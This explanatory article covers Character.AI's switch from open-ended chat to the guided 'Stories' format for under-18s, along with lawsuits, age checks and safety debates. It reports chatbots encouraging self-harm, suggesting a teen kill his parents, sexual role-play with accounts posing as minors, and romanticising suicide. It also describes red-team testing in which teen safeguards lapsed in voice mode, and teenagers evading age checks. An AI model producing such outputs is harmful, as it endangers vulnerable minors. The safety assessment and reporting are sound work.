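# Character.AI's Stories: the interactive fiction offered to teenagers in place of chat

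## Why did Character.AI need a replacement for teenagers' chats?

Character.AI is a website and phone app on which people chat with AI personas. In November 2025 its owner, the Californian company Character Technologies, stopped users under 18 from chatting freely with these personas and offered them Stories instead. Stories is illustrated interactive fiction in which the user steers the plot by picking from a few choices. Less than a year later the company filed for bankruptcy and sought a buyer, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

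### The service and its young users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, launched Character.AI in 2021. Both have since returned to Google, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The service's personas, called Characters, each have a name, a picture and a described personality, and are usually made by users rather than the company. A Character's maker can give it a voice and open it to the public, so that other people can talk to it by text, voice message or call, according to the *Character.AI* guide for parents from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions Characters that are video-game heroes or imitations of Elon Musk. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney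 General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds children's cartoon characters, and Characters that present themselves as therapists and doctors.

Open-ended chat was the main activity on Character.AI. The user types whatever they like, and the Character answers in its persona, often describing a gesture or facial expression. The exchange has no set plot or ending. According to the company, more than 6 million people used the service each day, for an average of 70 to 80 minutes.

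Character.AI allowed teenagers from the start. The minimum age was 13, or 16 in the European Union, according to *Is Character AI safe for kids?*, a guide from Qustodio, which makes parental-control software. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users only had to enter a date of birth and could easily enter a false one.

So nobody knows how many teenagers used Character.AI. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, put the share of users who gave an age under 18 at "sub-10 percent" in an interview for The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. He added that the company could not learn the real numbers until it had a way of detecting age. A second figure comes from a notice that a group of state attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy case, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises. It puts the American accounts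 opened by 13 March 2025 at more than 21.6 million, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. That is a little under 10 percent, in line with Anand's estimate. But both figures rest on declared ages, and a child who wants fewer restrictions has every reason to claim to be older, so the true share was probably higher. (Accounts are also not people: some users will have opened several, and many accounts will have been idle.)

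### Lawsuits and regulators

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversation with Characters. Hers was the first suit of its kind. She argued that these exchanges amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and had caused his breakdown and death, as Dupré recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). Two families in Texas later sued over the treatment of children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one of them to self-harm and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Parents in Colorado and New York also sued.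 The defendants in Garcia's case replied that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, and pointed to the alleged lack of age verification, as Moen (2026) notes in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. After that ruling, loose age checks put the company at legal as well as reputational risk.

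The same case drew regulators' attention. Several states opened investigations after Garcia sued, Bot Mutiny reports, and Democratic senators looked into the company's safety practices in 2025. That April, the non-profit Common Sense Media, working with a Stanford mental-health laboratory, concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI or services like it. By October, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, was questioning seven companies, including Character.AI, about their chatbots' effects on children, and California had just passed a law on AI companions. On 28 October, the day before the company's announcement, members of Congress proposed a bill to ban companies from providing such companions to minors.

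On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case, including the founders and Google, told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). A California probate court approved a wider "global settlement" in July. Garcia withdrew her suit for good on 15 October 2026, and Moen found that three more family suits ended the same way that month. The terms are not in the dockets. Because none of the family suits reached a verdict, no court has decided whether chatting with a Character harmed any of these children, and the suits are better evidence of the pressure on the company than of what chat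 does to teenagers.

Before removing chat for teenagers, Character.AI tried restricting it, and in 2024 gave them a separate, more limited version. It also stopped them from editing a Character's replies to get around the limits on suggestive content, and it showed a link to a suicide-prevention line when a conversation turned to self-harm, as TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes. Parents could later receive a summary of their child's activity, though not the conversations. All of these measures relied on the age that the user had typed in. Anand told The Verge that the under-18 audience shrank after the changes because teenagers went to other platforms "which are not as safe".

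### The announcement of 29 October 2025

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It immediately limited them to two hours of chat a day, and the limit would fall over the following weeks to zero by 25 November. If the average of 70 to 80 minutes a day held for teenagers too, the limit would have affected only the heavier users before it was lowered.

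Nolan quotes the company as saying that in the meantime it would be building an "under-18 experience" in which teenagers could make "videos, stories, and streams with Characters". This was the first sign of what became Stories. The company had given itself 27 days to produce something, unless work had already begun. It also promised to set up and fund the AI Safety Lab, a non-profit to research the safety of AI entertainment. A spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, told KQED for *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and gave young users lists of mental-health resources and other forums for teenagers.

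Sources differ by a day on when chat ended. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* dates the start of the removal to 24 November, in the United States first and then in other countries. The BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* and the Australian regulator both give 25 November. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company promised to end chat "no later than" 25 November, which allowed for a removal in stages. The two dates are then compatible, with the last phase starting in the United States on the 24th and the deadline falling on the 25th. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* describes a gradual phase-out that left minors with no chat as of Tuesday the 25th. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*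 puts the launch of Stories on the same day as the removal.

The 25 November date means less outside the United States. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the company was running its new age checks only on American accounts that day, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported no prompts. A 15-year-old in Canada who had signed up as an adult could presumably keep chatting. The reporting gives no date for completing the worldwide rollout.

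### How the company meant to tell teenagers from adults

To enforce a ban on chat for minors, Character.AI had to know which users were minors, and a typed-in birthday was no longer enough. Its new system, which it called age assurance, worked in stages. First, a model built in-house estimated the age of each new and existing user from the kinds of Characters they chose to talk to and other information from the site and third parties. If the model estimated that a user was under 18, the company moved that user to the teenagers' version, which kept its restricted chat until the November deadline.

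An adult whom the model mistook for a minor could appeal through Persona, an outside firm that verifies identities. Persona first asked for a selfie, then for a government identity document if the selfie didn't settle the person's age. Character.AI said that it would never see these documents and that Persona would delete them after a week, according to a second PiunikaWeb report (2025). Anand also said the company was working with Google to use the age checks in Google's sign-in system, which should reduce the number of adults the model mistook for minors.

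The sequence spares most of the service's roughly 20 million monthly users any paperwork. It also makes one kind of error harder to detect, because a teenager whom the model takes for an adult sees no prompt and has no reason to say anything, whereas an adult taken for a teenager loses chat and has a reason to complain. Anand accepted that some minors would get through and said that the aim was better accuracy, not perfection.

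### The reasons the company gave

In its blog post, the company attributed the change to the "evolving landscape around AI and teens". It wrote that it had seen news reports raising questions, and that regulators had asked about the content teenagers might encounter in chats. The regulators had also asked how open-ended chat in general might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", a phrase quoted by K-12 Dive, an education news site.

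That last clause best explains why the company needed a replacement. A stricter filter could address sexual or violent messages from Characters, and the company had been adding filters for a year. But a filter doesn't address a worry about open-ended chat itself, including the hours it takes up and the attachment a teenager may form to a persona that always answers. The company never said that it had found such an effect, but once it accepted the question as a reason to act, it had to offer teenagers a different activity rather than another version of the chatbot.

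Dupré pointed out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the post did not mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. The post did acknowledge pressure from regulators. Anand said in interviews that the court cases had not determined the timing. Outsiders cannot check this, and a company in litigation has good reason not to present a product change as an answer to the claims against it.

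### What teenagers kept, and how little they had used it

Teenagers did not lose their accounts. "We're not shutting down the app for under 18s," Anand said, as BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* quotes him. They could still open their old conversations and read them, though not add to them. TechRadar lists the features that stayed open alongside Stories:

- the Feed, where users post and browse one another's creations
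- Imagine, for pictures
- Avatar FX, for video
- Streams, in which Characters interact with each other

Reports differ on whether teenagers could still make new Characters. The Verge reports that they could, while *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that they could no longer create chatbots.

People had come to Character.AI to talk, even though its other features gave them a fair amount to do. Anand, the chief executive, acknowledged to The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on those features than on chat, and he called the ban a "very, very bold move" for that reason. He gave no figure and was speaking of users in general, so teenagers may have divided their time somewhat differently. Still, his account is more believable than most of what the company said that autumn, because he was admitting a commercial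 weakness. It means that the features left to teenagers had been available alongside chat all along, and users had not spent much time on them.

The company knew the change would be unpopular, and told its teenage users it was "deeply sorry" to remove a key feature that most of them had used within the rules. Anand hoped they would "migrate to these other experiences", and that games, short videos and storytelling would improve enough to win back those who had left. He called this the company's "big bet". Stories, the first format it built specifically for teenagers, had to keep users who had mostly come to chat.

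## How does a Story work, and how does it differ from a chat?

The AI tells a Story in segments. At set places, called choice points, it stops until the user picks one of a few options, and that choice determines the next segment.

Stories replaced chat for teenagers, while adults could use both. The company presented Stories as its first format made for teenagers, but launched it for all users on both the app and the website, according to VOI's *Character.AI Introduces Stories Feature, Safe Faction Visualization For Teenagers*. Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI debuts choose-your-own-adventure Stories for teens amid ongoing scrutiny* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, quotes the company's description of it as "built for all users — especially teens".

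### Making a Story

Moen (2025), in *Character.AI Launches 'Stories' for Interactive Adventures*, summarises the company's blog post of 25 November 2025 introducing the format. Engadget and VOI describe the same steps, but they were also repeating the company's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

The user starts by picking two or three Characters. These can be other people's, because making a Character public lets others use it in their Stories, according to Vodafone's guide for parents. A Character's maker can write a definition, which describes how the Character should talk and act. Internet Matters' *What is Character AI?* explains that, in chat, a Character defined as depressed will reply like a depressed person. The launch coverage doesn't explain how much of a definition carries over into a Story, so the user may mainly be choosing names and faces.

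Next the user chooses a genre and supplies a premise, a short description of the Story's opening situation. The user can write the premise or have the AI generate it. The AI then narrates the Story.

Users can create their own Stories or skip the set-up and play other people's, according to Hwb. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, says under-18s can only watch videos and play "pre-created scenes". It doesn't mention Stories by name, and may be describing Scenes, another Character.AI format in which Characters act out short dialogues that other users can play. In its launch post, Character.AI invited users to create Stories and made no exception for teenagers, so teenagers could probably write their own.

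### Playing one

Graham Barlow, who edits TechRadar's AI coverage, tried Stories when it came out, using a ready-made template called *Cafés and Cloaks – The Chronicles of Princess Ira*. Its heroine is a vampire princess who is hiding from the Royal Guards and trying to live a normal life working in a magical café.

Each segment came with an illustration. The story stopped at fixed points, where Barlow had to pick his next action from three choices. He could not talk freely with the princess or any other character. He found this "a bit restrictive", and it reminded him of the gamebooks he had read as a teenager, in which the reader turns to a different page depending on the choice. He liked the visual presentation, but thought the company might need something between unrestricted chat and three fixed options to win teenagers over.

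This is one adult's opinion of one template. Someone who had picked favourite Characters and written the premise might have enjoyed it more, although the choice points would presumably have worked the same way. Barlow's description of the mechanics is more useful than his verdict, because he saw them himself rather than paraphrasing the launch post. He doesn't say how many choice points he met or how long the Story lasted, and the company promised only that choices would be frequent.

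After reaching an ending, the user can replay the Story with different decisions to look for another. The user can also share the Story on the Feed, where friends can compare their endings. According to Vodafone's guide, users can also like shared Stories there, reshare or remix highlights from them, and follow creators.

### Two earlier versions

Character.AI probably began working on Stories well before it announced the end of teenagers' chats. TestingCatalog, a site that reports on unreleased software features, saw two test versions.

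Stories first appeared as a closed test on phones, which TestingCatalog's *Character AI tests new Stories feature ahead of official release* describes. The user typed a prompt and selected one Character, and the app produced a vertical series of images with text over them, which the user swiped through to read. The app seemed to generate each new part in real time, and the tester had not managed to reach the end of a Story.

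The second version was closer to the released one. According to TestingCatalog's *Character AI Stories beta introduces genre selection and path selection*, it added a menu of genres, including science fiction, mystery and horror, and let the user select more than one Character. The user could also influence the plot for the first time, by choosing between two continuations. Stories now had an ending, and the user could go back to explore alternatives. A single image, which depended on the genre, illustrated the whole Story. By the time Barlow played *Cafés and Cloaks*, the user had three options to choose from and every segment had its own picture.

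Neither report is dated or mentions a version for minors. The second says that the company had not yet announced the feature, which suggests that report was published before 29 October 2025, when the company named "stories" among the features it was building for teenagers. TestingCatalog expected the vertical format to suit Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok.

Character.AI was most likely developing Stories as a general feature, meant for sharing, and gave it to teenagers as a replacement when it decided to end their chats. The test version already had choice points, so the company may not have devised them as a safety measure. It could still have adapted the format for teenagers before launch in ways it did not describe.

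### Five differences from chat

| | Open-ended chat | Story |
|---|---|---|
| **What the user can type** | Anything, in every message | A premise, if the user chooses to write one; after that, the user only picks options |
| **Who leads** | Either side can change the subject | The AI narrates and offers the options |
| **Whether it ends** | No set ending | Yes, with alternative endings on replay |
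| **Whether the Character addresses the user personally** | Yes | Unknown |
| **What the service remembers** | Recent chats, and facts the user has marked to keep | Unknown, apart from a promise about old chats |

A user who loses interest in the plot can change the subject more easily in a chat than in a Story. If the user mentions a bad day at school during a chat about dragons, the Character will usually respond to that, but in a Story the user can mention it only if one of the options is about it. The user does have some control at the start, through the genre and premise, and Engadget considered the format much more customisable than an ordinary visual novel app. A Story also has an ending, but this doesn't necessarily limit the time a person spends on the app, since the user can replay the Story or start another.

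In chat, a Character speaks to the user, and Hwb notes that the conversation feels genuine because the AI stays in character. It is harder to tell whether a Character in a Story also speaks to the user. TechRadar calls the Characters "co-stars" and describes each choice as determining "your next action", which suggests that the user has a part in the story, but VOI presents the chosen Characters as the stars. None of the launch reports reproduces a passage from a Story, so they do not show whether a Character might address the user by name or only talk to the other Characters.

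It is also unclear what a Story retains from old chats or earlier Stories. In chat, a Character retains information from recent conversations, and the user can choose certain facts for it to keep permanently, according to Hwb. Vodafone's guide mentions an automated memory system on adult accounts. For Stories, the company promised not to reuse "sensitive or previously undetected content" from old chats, according to the article that Creative Collaboration reposted. That promise does not rule out using harmless details from a teenager's old chats, such as a pet's name, and it does not cover what might pass from one Story to the next.

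The service needs very little memory within a single Story. A printed gamebook stores nothing about its reader, but the page the reader has reached depends on every earlier choice. A Story could work the same way, or the AI could receive the full text so far each time it writes a new segment.

### How much a user can say with five picks

A small calculation shows how a Story can offer many routes and still take in very little from the user. The numbers are an illustration, since the company did not give the length of a Story. Suppose there are five choice points with three options at each, and that routes never rejoin. The number of different routes is then

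3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁵ = 243.

With two options at each point, as in the test version, there would be only 32, so the third option makes a large difference to someone who likes to replay.

But the user has made only five picks, all from actions the AI proposed. Singling out one route from 243 takes about 7.9 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 243), slightly less than the 8 bits a computer normally uses to store one plain letter. In a single chat message, the user can say anything, including things about their own life that no one had thought to offer as an option.

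The premise is an exception. A user who writes one is typing free text, just as in a chat, and could describe a real classmate, or a situation much like their own, and let the AI continue from there. Choosing the auto-generated premise avoids this, but the user decides which to use. The company's published description also doesn't mention a limit on the number of Stories a user can start. In principle, then, someone could write a premise, read the opening, and start again with another premise that follows on from it. This would be a slow and awkward way to hold a conversation, and there is no report of anyone doing it. It does mean that the restriction to set options applies only once a Story is under way. (Whether the restriction makes teenagers safer is a separate question.)

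### What the company did not publish

The launch coverage leaves out several details that a parent or researcher would need in order to judge the format:

- which AI model writes the Stories, and which one draws the pictures
- what content rules apply, and whether they differ for adults and teenagers
- how long a premise can be, and how the service checks it
- how many choice points a Story has
- whether the branches exist before the user starts, or the AI generates them as the user goes along

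A person can check a branch before a teenager reads it only if it was written in advance. If the AI writes each segment on the spot, two friends who make the same choices might read different text.

Stories that users make themselves are more likely to be generated live. The AI can't write anything before it has the premise, and writing every branch at that point would be wasteful. In the example above, with an opening segment and a new one after every pick, all the branches together would contain 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 segments, each with its own illustration, but one play-through uses only six. Routes that rejoin, as they do in many gamebooks, would reduce the total. TestingCatalog's tester also thought the earliest version was generating text live, although the company may have changed this before release. However, the company could have prepared a template such as *Cafés and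 Cloaks* in advance and reused it for every player.

Under-18s use a separate model with "additional and more conservative classifiers", according to Character.AI's community guidelines as of May 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model*. Classifiers are programs that sort text into categories, here to catch sensitive material. Teenagers can also reach only a narrower set of the hundreds of millions of Characters that users have made. Both restrictions may well apply to Stories, but the clause doesn't mention the format. It also describes filtering what the model writes, so it doesn't explain what happens to a premise that a teenager has typed.

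## Is Stories safer than open-ended chat?

Stories is probably safer than open-ended chat for a teenager who uses it instead, because a Story gives the AI far fewer chances to respond badly to something personal. This judgement is based on the design, since nobody appears to have published a safety test of Stories, or of any similar AI fiction, with minors. A teenager the company mistakes for an adult can still use open-ended chat.

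### The company's claim

In its launch post, Character.AI called Stories "a guided way to create and explore fiction" in place of open-ended chat. The post, as quoted by Dataconomy, said Stories and the other non-chat features would let teenagers "continue engaging with their favorite Characters in a safety-first setting". "Safety-first" describes the company's priorities, but doesn't specify which harms it had in mind or how much safer than chat it expected Stories to be. The launch coverage mentions no testing to support the description.

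Character.AI promised not to reuse sensitive or "previously undetected" content from old chats, according to a Mashable article reposted by Creative Collaboration. The promise suggests that the company knew its filters had missed things. If kept, it would stop an old sexual conversation from shaping a new Story, but it would not limit what else the Story might contain.

### What testers found in chat

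The most detailed outside test of chat is Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), dated 10 April, more than seven months before Stories launched. The testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. They tried to provoke bad behaviour in areas including sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, hate, substance abuse and self-harm.

Characters refused many prompts from the teenage accounts, but the testers still got sexual conversations and dangerous advice. Some testers found that the safeguards for teenagers seemed to disappear when they switched from typing to speaking. In one spoken conversation, a Character was willing to behave sexually towards a tester who had said they were 14. Common Sense Media rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Testing designed to find failures can show that they are possible, but not how often an ordinary teenager would encounter them.

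Many Characters role-play or help to write stories and poems, and in its assessment Common Sense Media also thought this could "ignite imagination". But it argued that users couldn't separate the good from the bad, because a Character that helps with a story will also take up almost any other subject or kind of relationship. In principle, Stories is a reasonable answer to that argument, because it keeps the fiction and removes the companion that will talk about anything. So the April rating can't simply be applied to Stories.

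Graham Barlow, who tried Stories for TechRadar, called it a "safe, structured stand-in" for chat, but he had played one ready-made template and was not looking for harmful content. Without a proper test, the best anyone can do is consider how the design would change each harm.

### Sexual and violent content

In chat, a user can steer towards explicit material one message at a time. One of Common Sense Media's testers, using an account modelled on a 17-year-old girl, proposed a role-play between a teacher and a pupil, and the Character gave a sexual reply. Once a Story is under way, the reader has nowhere to type such a proposal, so it can come up only if the AI offers it.

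The restriction also limits repeated attempts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a filter misses one attempt in a hundred and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who tries once has a 1 percent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 times in a long chat has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In a Story the user can try once, in the premise, and then has to start another Story to try again. (This covers only deliberate attempts. The AI could still write something unsuitable in any segment without prompting.)

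Shared Stories are harder to assess because adults can make them too, and none of the published descriptions explains whether a teenager can open a Story whose premise an adult wrote. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes chief executive Karandeep Anand, who said in August 2025, before Stories existed, that automated classifiers, safety staff and the community would moderate the Feed, and that users could hide or flag posts. Flagging works only after someone has seen the material, and the company's record with user-made content was poor. The complaint cites a 2024 press investigation in which a reporter, using an account with a declared age of 16, reached a Character that encouraged extreme dieting. A warning appeared only after the harmful exchange, and the conversation could continue.

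The same complaint, which Attorney General Russell Coleman filed on 8 January 2026, comes closest to an outside check of Stories. Coleman alleges that minors can use the format to set up scenarios between AI bots that show "explicit and romantic relationships and violence". He gives no example of such a Story and doesn't explain how his office found any. The wording is also very broad, since romance and violence are common in novels for teenagers, and a format that offered horror as a genre in testing was bound to include some violence. If "explicit" means sexually explicit, the allegation is serious, but checking it would require a sample of actual Stories.

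### Encouragement of self-harm

The design of Stories probably helps most by preventing readers from confiding in a Character. In chat, the danger often begins when a user does this and the Character answers in its persona. After Megan Garcia sued in 2024, Dupré and her colleagues found many Characters devoted to suicide. Some were described as skilled in preventing it but drew users into role-plays that romanticised it, and one discouraged the tester from contacting a crisis line. A Story has no message box once the plot begins, so the reader can't prompt an answer like that. Unlike a filter, this protection doesn't depend on the service recognising what the user means.

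When teenagers pick options instead of typing, the service loses a way of noticing that a user is in trouble. The chat service showed a link to a suicide-prevention line when the user typed certain phrases, but a teenager picking between three options types nothing. The loss may be small, because a user could ignore such prompts. Researchers for *60 Minutes*, an American television programme, clicked past a suicide-help message and carried on chatting, according to the Kentucky Attorney General.

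The premise remains a weak point because a teenager could describe their own situation in it, and the AI could then write a plot that romanticizes death or offers a harmful act as an option. There is no report of either happening.

### Emotional dependence

Common Sense Media says users become attached because characters behave like people, talking about their feelings and opinions, continuing a relationship from one conversation to the next, and sometimes insisting that they are real. Hwb adds that characters are always available and reply instantly, which can lead young people to depend on them.

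A Story weakens most of these. The AI tells a tale with an ending, and the user can't make small talk with a Character. Coleman's description of scenarios "between AI bots" suggests that the Characters mainly interact with one another, which would make the teenager more of a reader than a conversation partner.

But the company was also offering teenagers more time with "their favorite Characters". Someone who thinks of a Character as a boyfriend can cast him in one romance after another and give the heroine their own name. Stories might then prolong an attachment that the end of chat was supposed to break. It might equally ease the break by making it less sudden. Many people are fond of characters in novels and television series without harm, so liking a Character is not in itself a warning sign. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers for weeks or months to find out which effect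 is stronger. A test like Common Sense Media's, in which adults try to provoke bad replies, wouldn't show this.

One objection to the October announcement was that the changes left in place the design features behind emotional dependence (Fortune, 2025). This is true for adults, who still have chat. It is less convincing for teenagers who moved to Stories, because they lost the personal replies, though the characters have the same names and faces.

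### Compulsive use

A Story's ending gives the user a natural place to stop, which chat lacks because every reply invites another message. The ending helps only if the user stops there instead of replaying the Story or opening another. In the earlier example of five choice points with three options each, reading all 243 routes would take about 20 hours at five minutes per route. Few users would do that, but those who want to keep reading won't run out of material.

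The company's two-hour daily limit applied to chat, and the launch coverage mentions no limit for Stories. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists a "2-hour limit on daily use" for the teenagers' version but doesn't say whether the limit remained after chat ended. Since October 2024, the service had also notified users after an hour-long session. The activity summaries for parents included the time spent, but according to press coverage that Coleman cites, a teenager could avoid them by changing the email address on the account. The design offers less protection against this harm than against the other three.

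### Critics and defenders

Most of the published criticism dates from October 2025, before anyone outside the company had seen Stories. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, called the ban on open-ended chat for minors a "good first step". But she argued that it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults are also open to manipulation. She added that the company had talked about other entertainment for minors without explaining what it meant.

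The launch of Stories partly answered her second point by showing people the format, though not the rules for its content. Her first point still stands. The company did build a different product for teenagers, but under pressure from courts and regulators. It still needed users to come back often, so it had a reason to make Stories as absorbing as it could.

Others were more favourable. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing Character.AI, told the same reporter that this was "the only time in 30 years of litigation" he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. His praise counts for something because he was opposing the company in court. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the age limit to the voluntary ratings for films and video games. The company itself called its measures "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative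 than our peers" (quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). All of these comments were about the ban on chat, so they don't establish that Stories is safe.

One widely repeated criticism of Stories was originally a comment on chat. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) describes the Stories format and then reports that safety advocates called "the pivot" an admission about the company's product. The remark comes from a Mashable article of 25 November, which attributes it to a single unnamed advocate speaking "back in October". The advocate was discussing the new safeguards, and called them a "positive sign" as well as an admission that the products had been "inherently unsafe for young users from the beginning". The original remark was more balanced than YPulse's version suggests.

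A year later, the state attorneys general who filed a notice in the bankruptcy case did criticize Stories. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they objected that the restriction on minors' chats "does not reach" it. The notice takes its account figures from Kentucky's complaint, so the states may have relied on the complaint for this point too. If they did, their objection isn't a second, independent finding.

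### Minors whom the company takes for adults

Even if Stories is much safer than chat, it protects only the teenagers whom the company moves to it. Suppose the age checks identify 80 percent of teenage users, and switching from chat to Stories removes three quarters of the harm. The total harm then falls by 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. Both numbers are invented, and the company has published no error rate that could replace the first. The benefit would be smaller if the teenagers most attached to chat also try hardest to get round the checks.

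The ban may have made things worse for a few teenagers. Before it, a teenager who gave their real age could use the restricted version of chat. Afterwards, teenagers could keep chatting on Character.AI only by passing as adults, which put them on the adult version, with its less strict filters.

Hwb warns that users can easily enter a false date of birth, while the company said it had begun to introduce age assurance in the United States. These claims may both be right. The company's model also takes behaviour into account, so the service could accept a false birthday at sign-up and still identify the user as a minor later. Hwb's guide also describes the ban as still in progress and is written for families in Wales, where the new checks may not yet have arrived.

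The only outside test on record was done for *60 Minutes* and broadcast on 7 December 2025. The researchers logged in with a fake age, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. They did this after the company announced its changes, though possibly before the November deadline. The test confirms that the service accepted a false birthday. It is weaker evidence about the age model, which had little behaviour to assess in a new account. If the researchers were adults, the model would have been correct to treat them as adults. A better test would use accounts that real teenagers had been using for some time.

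Nobody seems to have published a safety comparison of Stories and open-ended chat in 2026. In January of that year, Coleman alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat with a fake birthdate or other well-known workarounds, but he did so "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes without claiming first-hand knowledge. In October the states repeated that minors could get round the restriction. They also pointed out that the restriction was voluntary, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a future buyer could reverse it. A buyer could therefore restore teenagers' access to open-ended chat without changing Stories.

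## How did teenagers respond, and what became of Stories?

Most of the teenagers who reacted publicly to the end of chat were upset, though some were relieved. Almost nothing is known about what they thought of Stories, and no figures are known for how many played it. In early December 2026 the company was bankrupt and awaiting court approval for a sale that would exclude under-18s' accounts.

### Reactions to losing chat

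The first reactions came before Stories existed. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* collected comments posted on the Character.AI Reddit forum in the week after the October 2025 announcement. Many objectors described themselves as minors. They blamed the company's developers, parents who had raised safety concerns, and sometimes one another. "I very much blame my own fellow teenagers over anything," one wrote.

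Others were torn. One self-described minor reported spending 13 hours a day on Character.AI and believed it had stunted their social skills, but also wrote that it "kinda keeps me alive". Several welcomed the ban, including one who had tried and failed to quit and wrote that "having it taken away is for the better". Some adults on the forum also supported the ban in principle but refused to upload identity documents to prove their age.

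Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) summarises the Wall Street Journal's interviews with teenagers when the cut-off arrived in late November. Olga Lopez, who was 13, said she was "losing the memories I had with these bots". Another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Teenagers could still read and download their old conversations, so Lopez probably meant that the Characters would no longer add to them.

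Character.AI had expected some distress. It consulted teenagers through ConnectSafely, a non-profit, about how to explain the ban, and worked with two services, Koko and ThroughLine, to direct users at risk to help. KQED reported that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still feared the sudden loss of chat could lead some young people to harm themselves, and asked the state to issue a public warning. No known study followed teenagers through the cut-off to see whether this happened.

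These accounts can't show how most teenagers felt. Those who lost interest in Character.AI without much regret had little reason to post on a forum, and nobody checked the posters' ages.

### What studies of forum posts add

Researchers have studied much larger collections of posts, though with the same two weaknesses. The largest, in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), covers several companion apps, including Character.AI. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit forums and searched them for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. They then used an AI model to select posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of school.

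In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of those the model attributed to teenagers had the same label in the reference data. The model identified 74 percent of the posts with that label. After further filtering, the researchers had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 people, which they sorted into 53 topics.

Some of these users supported protections for minors but objected to losing access altogether. They wanted platforms to block sexual material but still let teenagers use them for creativity and comfort. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because of their age. Another stopped using a platform when it asked to verify their face. The researchers concluded that users could favour stronger protection and still consider an abrupt, total restriction harmful.

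The group of topics that includes these complaints appears in 401 posts, or about 10 percent of the total. This share isn't an estimate of how many teenagers opposed age limits, because the group also covers other subjects and the researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress.

An earlier study helps explain why some teenagers were relieved. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined posts by self-described teenagers from before the ban. Their most common reason for wanting to cut down on Character.AI was that they had come to feel it had harmed their lives. Others gradually stopped using it once they had more contact with people, or left because they found it too censored. Stories was unlikely to win back the last group, since it gave them even less freedom than the filtered chat they had disliked.

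How well Stories could replace chat also depends on what teenagers had used chat for. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, analysed discussions among 4,172 users of Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Of these users, 59 percent made their own Characters and half were aged 13 to 17. The company had said that less than 10 percent of its users were under 18, based on declared age. Both age figures could be accurate, because the Discord server attracted the most engaged users.

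Blake and colleagues identified three purposes: managing emotions, experimenting creatively and working out one's identity. Their data predate Stories, but it seems best suited to the second, since a teenager can put favourite Characters into a new plot and see what happens. The other two depend much more on the user's own words. One Character.AI user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues had tried out different pronouns in chat, and another had practised romantic conversations before confessing to a crush. Both are hard to do in Stories, where the user picks from three actions.

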